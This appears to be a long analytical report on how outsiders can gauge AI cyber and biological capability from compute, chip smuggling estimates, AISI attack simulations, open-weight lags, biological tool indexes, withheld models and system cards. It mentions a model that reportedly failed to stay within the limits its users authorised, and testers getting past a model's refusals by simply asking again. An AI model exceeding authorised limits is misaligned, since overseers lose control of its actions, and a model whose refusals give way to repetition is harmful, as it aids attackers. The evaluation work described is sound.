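Limited compute is therefore good evidence that an organisation hasn't trained a frontier general-purpose model, but weak evidence that it hasn't trained a biological one. An organisation with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model from scratch, but only two months to train a model the size of Evo 2. It could also rent the chips, since Evo 2's training would take about 1.4 million chip-hours and cost less than $3 million at $2 an hour.

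Many useful biological models took even less compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its leading developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a six-hundredth of Evo 2's total. If a developer releases its model openly, later users can skip most of the training.

The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was lower because a model can learn a great deal about proteins or genomes from far less computation than a general-purpose chatbot needs. The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

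The biological threshold covered only part of the problem even while it was in force. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already passed it when the order appeared. This Chinese protein model was trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers had no duty to report to the US government. AlphaFold 2 fell far below the threshold. A general-purpose model trained on every virology paper on the internet would have come under the 10²⁶ threshold instead, because biological sequences made up little of its training data.

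FLOP counts also don't show which sequences a model learned from, which matters more than compute to an analyst worried about pathogens. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A second model trained on the same number of sequences, but with those viruses included, would have used the same chips for the same length of time.

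The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. Whether a cluster exceeds that threshold can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so the 100 MW site would have fallen below it. The chips run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would have put the site above the threshold and required a report.

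### Training a model and running many agents

In cyber, computing power matters for running models as well as training them. A group that wants to attack computer networks may use a model that somebody else trained, but it then needs enough computing power to run many copies of the model as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same chips can be used for training and for running models, so neither a purchase order nor a data centre's cooling towers show which the buyer intends to do.

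A rough calculation shows how different the two jobs are. Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, an H100 runs it at 10% of peak speed, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, one chip supports about 10 agents. A 100 MW site with 77,000 chips would support about 770,000. These inputs are invented, and real speeds vary a lot with the model and the length of the task.

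On these assumptions, an operation with 1,000 agents would need only about 100 chips. A buyer of 100 chips is hard to distinguish from thousands of ordinary businesses, and a group that rents chips by the hour or uses a commercial model through a cloud service buys none. Data on compute can show the maximum number of agents a government or large company could run, but they offer almost no evidence about whether a criminal group has enough compute for a serious campaign.

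H100-equivalents are also a poor unit for this purpose. They measure arithmetic speed, but running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, which has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs about as well at running some models. An analyst who counted a Chinese company's H20s in H100-equivalents could judge its capacity to train models correctly but badly underestimate how many agents it could run. Pilz and colleagues recommend using memory bandwidth instead to measure capacity for running models.

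### Ordinary data centres

Many sites with heavy, steady power use have nothing to do with advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (a 70% confidence interval). This estimate is probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Aluminium smelters and chip factories also run around the clock.

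An analyst who finds an unexplained 10 MW load therefore has hundreds of innocent explanations to rule out. Cooling towers on an unusually small building help to rule some out, and this sign seems to work well above 10 MW. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images, but missed all four of the smaller ones.

A 1 MW data centre can power 640 H100s, enough to train a model like Evo 2. It needs the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, so its cooling equipment doesn't distinguish it in satellite images. The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find is about ten times larger than this one, which would already be large enough to matter for biology.

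### China and the Top500

The Top500 is a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Entry is voluntary, and in 2022 China stopped submitting its systems.

The withdrawal from the list is strong evidence that publicity had become risky for Chinese operators, but only weak evidence about their AI work, including any secret programme. The United States had responded to several announcements of Chinese supercomputers by restricting exports to the companies and centres behind them, including Sugon and Phytium, out of concern about military use. Any Chinese operator with American chips therefore had a good reason to stay off the list, whatever it was using them for.

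Observers also lost less than it seemed. Pilz and colleagues found that their data covered 13% of China's total in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, based on a market-research estimate of that total. Other sources had filled the gap. The Top500 was also a poor guide to AI, because it ranks machines by high-precision arithmetic that AI training rarely uses. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on its benchmark, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

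Pilz and colleagues do not reveal how they found the Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost their contents or begun serving malware. This protects the sources, but readers can't check the Chinese figures without asking for access.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has banned the export of the most advanced AI chips to China, so the number of these chips in China depends partly on smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In 2023 they had given only a 50% chance that the number would exceed 12,500.

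Grunewald and Fist drew on reports from six news outlets and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. An official count isn't likely soon, because the American agency responsible had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia.

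Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate is about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI calculated the number in two ways, one starting with chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other with the number of sellers in China and how much each sold.

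The first method is uncertain because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips public allegations cover. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the real total would be 375,000 if they cover 80% of it and 3 million if they cover 10%. Epoch AI used a median estimate of about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false. One of the less certain cases is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or somewhere else.

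Three public estimates of smuggling broadly agree, but two of them draw on the third, from CNAS. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built his estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller handles, the other two estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

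Smuggling figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, generally legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these and estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic chips make up much of the rest. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his network of companies aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If it succeeds, American sales figures and customs records will cover a shrinking share of China's compute.

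### DeepSeek's hardware and costs

DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because of how little compute it had reported using. A month earlier, it said it had trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

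Many people repeated this figure as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Pilz and colleagues thought DeepSeek probably owned 30,000 H20s but left these chips out of their analysis because they couldn't tell whether they were all in one place.

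The two cost figures measure different things and could both be right. DeepSeek said its $5.6 million covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of buying the chips.

Outsiders can partly check the smaller figure. Training compute is commonly approximated as six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.8 million GPU-hours would require each H800 to run at about a third of its 16-bit peak speed, which is plausible. However, the check relies on DeepSeek's own account of its training data, and it can't show how many chips the company had or whether any were smuggled, which is still disputed.

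The cluster that DeepSeek described would draw only about 3 MW, too little for satellite surveys to find reliably. Even an analyst who had found it would probably have underrated V3, because the model performed about as well as others trained with several times as much compute. The larger estimate of DeepSeek's hardware would have been the better guide, because a company with tens of thousands of chips can run the many experiments that make an efficient final training run possible.

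### How much compute could escape a count

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and restrict chips to licensed customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks a determined search by the authorities could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and the manufacturers' customer records would lead to many of the others.

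In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by the start of the agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins a year in advance and runs the effort competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's monitoring policies. The estimate is a forecast about a treaty that doesn't exist, so it does not show how much compute anyone is hiding now. The group says its members' intuitions differed and that it remains very uncertain.

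A small percentage of the world's chips can still be a large number. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the story, the covert project has about 500,000, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than six times as much as the 100 MW site.

The AI Futures Project argues that such a project would still progress slowly, because it would have a tiny fraction of the compute available to everyone else. This is a reasonable argument about a race to build the most advanced general-purpose AI, but it has little bearing on biology, where the question is whether a project can reach a fixed level of capability rather than keep up with a rival. The 640 chips needed for Evo 2 are about 0.0003% of the scenario's total, roughly 1/300 of the low end of the estimated range.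 A chip count accurate enough to prevent a secret race could therefore still miss projects large enough to train biological design tools like Evo 2.

### The dispute over compute as a measure of danger

Supporters of tracking compute point out that chips are physical objects that can be counted, while data and algorithms can be copied in seconds. Very few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because improvements in distributed training will let many small sites act as a single large one.

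Regulators can also use compute as an indicator before a model exists, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody can test a model's virology capabilities until it has been trained. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Critics reply that training compute is a poor measure of risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, for example, has argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further or letting it reason for longer, which need not add much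 to its total training compute. A large model with strong safeguards may also be less dangerous than a small one trained on hazardous data.

Much of this disagreement depends on where a dangerous ability first appears. If it appears first in the largest general-purpose models, as advanced hacking seems to have done with Mythos Preview, testers can use compute to identify the few developers who might have it next. The threshold then helps them decide whom to examine, and it matters less that smaller models will catch up later, provided that defenders use the time. If the ability can appear first in a specialised model, as it can in biology, the threshold misses that model.

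Lowering the threshold would catch more of the specialised models but would be harder to enforce. Proposed international agreements would ban training outright above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and only the strictest would have stopped Evo 2. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would need to monitor facilities of around 1 MW. There are perhaps a thousand data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 90-day run at the old American threshold for biology would need only a room drawing about 0.05 MW, as much power as a few dozen homes use.

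## What do released and withheld models reveal?

A developer's chips and electricity supply indicate roughly how large a model it could train, but not what the model can do. A release is the strongest public indicator of capability because outsiders can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. A model without hacking skills is very unlikely to complete a long attack on a network by luck, so success is very strong evidence that a model has those skills.

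A released model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence than a success. The model may have refused the task, the testers may have stopped too early, or the developer may have kept a stronger version for itself. A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is, for instance by training it to refuse. Making it look stronger on tasks it has never seen is much harder. Tests of a released model therefore give only a lower bound on the capabilities its developer has.

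How close that bound comes to the truth depends partly on the testers' access:

| What outsiders get | What they can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot or paid interface | The model with its safeguards on | Abilities that the safeguards block, and stronger internal versions |
| Special access before or after release | The model with fewer safeguards, if the developer agrees | Later versions, and results the testers keep confidential |
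| Open weights | The model itself, even after further training to remove its refusals | Stronger models the developer has not released |
| Published results only | Nothing, unless the outputs can be checked | The tests the developer left out, and how it ran the rest |

### How safeguards and weak tests hide ability

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still know the answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a tracker that measures how models respond to risky biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers adjust their safeguards without releasing a new model. If a model starts answering fewer virology questions within a few days, the cause is probably a change in its safeguards rather than a loss of knowledge.

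Testers can also underrate a model by allowing it too few tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that results under this limit understate what the best models can do. On longer simulated attacks AISI allows 100 million tokens, and the models' results are still improving at that limit. A run of that length costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a serious attacker could afford a longer one.

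Some tests are too easy. Only six of AISI's shorter tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. Without a token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they could manage. The test then shows that both models are good, but not how good they are or which is better.

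### The 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known long test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

| Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
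| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 |

No model had finished the simulated attack before Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck before reaching that simulation's industrial control systems.

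Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Small samples matter even more when a model fails every time, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

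The newer version of Mythos Preview had the same name as the first, so anyone who watched only for new releases would have missed the change. The shared name also caused confusion. Epoch AI explains that some evaluators had tested an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. People who said the two companies' models were about equal were often right about the version they meant.

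Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one measure. Most of them test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this measure, the partners' version was 7 months (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The lower bound applies to the test conditions, and real networks can be harder to attack. AISI's simulations have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

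### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model can spread a capability much further than a model its developer controls. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and the developer can't take it back. Defenders therefore want to know how long they have after the first powerful closed model appears before an open one matches it.

In July 2026 AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier American ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

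The method matches each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it performed only as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of almost seven months. AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has many more of them.

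The range makes V4-Pro look more capable than it is. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model in cyber even when it was released. But V4-Pro was far cheaper, at an estimated $1.19 for a run of 100 million tokens. Its safeguards made little difference, because it refused only occasionally and the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

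A model's lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, a model four to seven months behind the leader could handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long.

The lag also gives a rough date for a capability's spread:

expected date of an open equivalent = release date of the closed model + lag

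Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. The older lag of six to ten months would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns against assuming that open models will repeat the recent jump at the same speed.

Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese model, supports that warning. CAISI (2026), as the US government's testing centre was then called, and AISI jointly tested it in July and found that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing. So open models were still advancing, but had not caught up with Mythos Preview after three months.

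The Decoder says distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could be one reason for Kimi K3's weakness. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, restricting access to a model would delay their copies of it, and the usual lag would underestimate how long they would take to match Mythos Preview.

None of this measures what Chinese developers have not released. If a company had a model as good as Opus 4.6 in March 2026 but released it in June, the measured lag would be four months, although the company was only one month behind. A military laboratory that never releases its models would not affect the figure. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models, so the real gap between the best Chinese and American models could be smaller or larger than four to seven months. The figure is much more useful to a defender worried about criminals downloading a model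 than to an official worried about the Chinese state.

### The index of biological tools

Most biological design tools come from universities that publish their work, so outsiders can examine many more of them than they can chatbots. In 2025 RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of such tools. They found more than 1,100, mainly by searching the scientific literature, in eight categories that include protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting the properties of pathogens. (The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the total as 1,107, and slides by Sana Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, give it as 1,131.)

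RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* then assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. It scored each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available the tool was, and combined the scores into a rating. Thirteen tools were Red, meaning high concern, and 15 were Amber, meaning that they needed a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

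The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the result in two percentages that many others have repeated: 23% of the top tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 13 of the 57 tools were rated Red, the high-misuse category, and eight of those were fully open source. The researchers picked the 57 for their advanced abilities and variety, so the 23% doesn't apply to biological tools in general.

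The 61.5% figure has another weakness because availability counts towards a tool's rating, so an open tool is more likely to be Red than an equally capable closed one. The index found no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant abilities and their accessibility, which is a better guide to developers' behaviour. Developers apparently did not keep the more dangerous tools more private.

A Red rating is a reason to test a tool, since the rating itself isn't based on a test. Zakaria recommends that evaluators urgently examine the priority tools in more depth, including by trying to misuse them. Readers can't do this with the index alone because it doesn't name them. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid guiding would-be attackers. They tried to assemble a comparable list of protein-engineering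 tools from Epoch AI's data, but the influential tool ProteinMPNN was missing.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biological models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguards, or 1.4% if leading general-purpose language models are excluded. About 58% provide the code needed to run them, but only 23% provide their weights. An analyst who counts "open" models therefore has to say which part is open, since code without trained weights can leave the user with a lot of work.

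When developers of specialised tools do add protection, they sometimes remove dangerous sequences from the training data, as Evo 2's developers did. If the weights are public, someone who has those sequences may be able to give the model the missing ability by training it on them. A test of the released model would then underestimate what a skilled user could do with it.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little insight into models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. These companies have good data and strong commercial reasons to keep their best models private. The public record of biology models is therefore broad but may omit some of the most capable ones.

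### Benchmarks and the laboratory

A model's biological capabilities may be hard to assess even when outsiders can test it freely, because producing a virus takes more than correct answers. By mid-2025, leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helped beginners do laboratory work.

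The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

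Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A difference of one person is no reason to think that AI hurt performance.

The trial also gives little reason to think that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

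The partial results are more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more people in the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That model was not part of the original plan, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

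The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benchmark scores did not carry over. Beginners could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, which an expert might have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The participant who relied on AI most used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about a seventieth of the number AISI allows in one simulated attack.

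The trial is the best public evidence on the question, but it does not set an upper limit on the danger. A trained biologist might get more from the same models, and later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Benchmarks in 2025 seem to have overstated how much AI helped beginners in the laboratory, though the trial can't show whether that was still true a year later.

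The gap between test performance and real-world use is narrower in cyber than in biology, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, without relying on a person's manual skill.

### Models that developers hold back

When a developer announces a model and then restricts access to it, outsiders learn that the model exists but can't fully test it. Recent cases differ in how much the developer withheld and in the reasons it gave.

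Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, and OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to approved users. Google DeepMind allows only selected researchers to use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biology research abilities from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

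OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, which let outsiders examine the model's work without having access to it (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so outsiders can verify those results without trusting OpenAI. The company warned that the other results might contain errors. The manuscripts are direct evidence that a developer's best model can be ahead of anything the public can test.

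Published outputs are a selection, and the manuscripts alone don't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computing power each success took. They are also about mathematics, so they support only a general inference about hacking or biology. In cyber, a developer could provide similar proof by giving a working exploit to the software's owner, who can run it. In biology, somebody would have to make the design in a laboratory, and publishing a dangerous design as proof would be reckless.

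### What a refusal to release signals

Withholding a model can suggest that it is dangerous, but a developer may also hold it back because it is unreliable, because it costs too much to run for millions of users, or because exclusivity is good advertising. OpenAI's Sam Altman has complained about "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he has an interest in the matter too.

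Each reason for withholding a model should lead to a different pattern of access. If the model is dangerous, the developer would probably restrict only the sensitive abilities, or give defenders access first. If it is unreliable, even trusted customers may not get it. If cost is the only reason, the developer would limit every kind of use and ease those limits as it obtained more chips. If the aim is publicity, the developer would probably make bold claims and give independent testers few chances to check them.

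On this reading, Anthropic's biology restrictions look like a response to danger, while GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been shelved because it was unreliable. These concerns can overlap, since a model that doesn't stay within its limits is more dangerous if it is also good at hacking.

Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic let AISI test it, and the results showed a real advance, which counts against the view that Anthropic's warnings were pure marketing. But some evidence suggests that the warnings overstated how exceptional the model was. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Both examples are about finding flaws, though,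 and the model has a much clearer lead in exploiting them.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI had not yet tested the stronger version. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, so two companies with similar results made different decisions. A restriction therefore depends on the developer's policy and appetite for risk as well as on the model, and outsiders can't rank developers by restrictions alone.

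Restricting a model does not guarantee that its abilities will stay rare. Anthropic and AISI both believe that cyber skills are a by-product of general progress. If so, other developers are likely to reach them without trying. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a similar possibility in biology: general-purpose models may come to approximate restricted specialised tools.

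A company that publicly restricts a model at least reveals that the model exists. The models that should worry outsiders most may leave no such trace, because a covert programme would not announce them.

### How to read a system card

A system card is often the only detailed source on a restricted model, and its most important sentences tend to be the most cautious. "We cannot rule out that the model gives meaningful help" means only that the developer's tests failed to exclude the possibility, not that the model gives such help or even that it probably does.

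Anthropic used this reasoning in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse. It had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule that out. That summer, Hong and colleagues gave their participants models from the same series, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and found no significant increase in completed work. The trial couldn't rule out a doubling of success on a typical task, so its result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong and supports the same cautious wording.

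The phrase "cannot rule out" also becomes more common as tests get too easy. If a model gets nearly every question right, the developer can no longer cite the test as evidence that the model is safe, even if nobody could use the model to cause harm. The phrase may therefore reflect the test's limits as much as the model's capabilities.

In an invented example, 20% of new models cross a danger threshold, and developers say they "cannot rule out" danger for about 95% of those models and about 40% of the rest. A model described this way has a 37% chance of being over the threshold, up from 20%. If the developer instead says it has ruled out danger, the chance falls to 2%. The second statement is more informative here only because the example assumes that the developer is honest and its tests rarely miss a dangerous model; if the tests were weak, the statement would be little evidence of safety.

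A reader should also check what a score counts. AISI usually reports the share of single attempts that succeed. OpenAI's system cards have reported the share of hacking challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score 10% on the first measure and 72% on the second. The first measure better reflects the situation of an attacker who will be caught after one mistake, and the second that of an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

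Scores from the same outside test are easier to compare. Several developers have reported results on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, which confirmed to Epoch AI that the numbers are comparable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Gemini 3 Pro's zero means that it did not finish these particular attacks with the tools, time and number of attempts it was given, not that it can't hack.

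A card may describe a model that the developer has since changed, or one with different safeguards from the public version. Before using a card as evidence, an analyst should record the version, the date, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had and how much computing power the testers allowed. If the card leaves out most of these details, its score is still a lower bound, but nobody outside the company can tell how far it falls below the model's actual capability.

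## What do attacks, vulnerability records and misuse reports reveal?

If someone breaks into a real network with an AI model's help, the attack gives a lower bound on what that person and model can do together. A successful test does too, but an attack is evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's choice of test. It doesn't show how much the model contributed and how much came from the attacker's own skill and tools.

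Attacks are late evidence, because the capability has to exist first. The public also sees only some of them. Somebody has to detect an attack, recognise that AI played a part and disclose it:

publicly known AI-assisted attacks = all AI-assisted attacks × share detected × share recognised as AI-assisted × share disclosed

In an invented example, attackers use AI in 200 attacks in a year. Defenders detect 30% of these attacks, recognise AI in a fifth of those they detect, and disclose half of the cases they recognise, so the public hears of six. If defenders recognise AI in two fifths of detected attacks the next year, the public hears of 12, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Counts of reported attacks are therefore poor evidence of a trend, but one well-documented attack can be good evidence that attacks of that kind are possible.

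### China's vulnerability database

How a government handles software flaws may indicate, before an attack, which ones its hackers want to use. China's National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) publishes known flaws so that organisations can fix them. An office of the Ministry of State Security runs the database, and the ministry's spies could exploit the same flaws.

In November 2017 the American security company Recorded Future published *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, which compares how quickly CNNVD and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published 17,940 flaws. These flaws all became public and entered both databases between September 2015 and September 2017. CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average, compared with 33 for NVD. Recorded Future therefore looked for unusual delays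 by CNNVD and found 268 flaws (1.5% of the total) that NVD had published within six days but CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to publish.

About 43% of these late flaws were high-severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. Recorded Future put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.016%. The longest delay, 236 days, was for a backdoor in Android phones that sent users' data to servers in China. CNNVD took 57 days to publish a Microsoft Office flaw that a suspected Chinese hacking group was using during that time. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably reviewed serious flaws for their usefulness to spies before CNNVD published them.

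The 43% is weaker evidence than it looks. NVD prioritizes serious flaws, so any set of flaws it published quickly will contain a higher share of serious ones than usual, regardless of what CNNVD did. Many of the flaws were also published in batches, so a calculation that treats them as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

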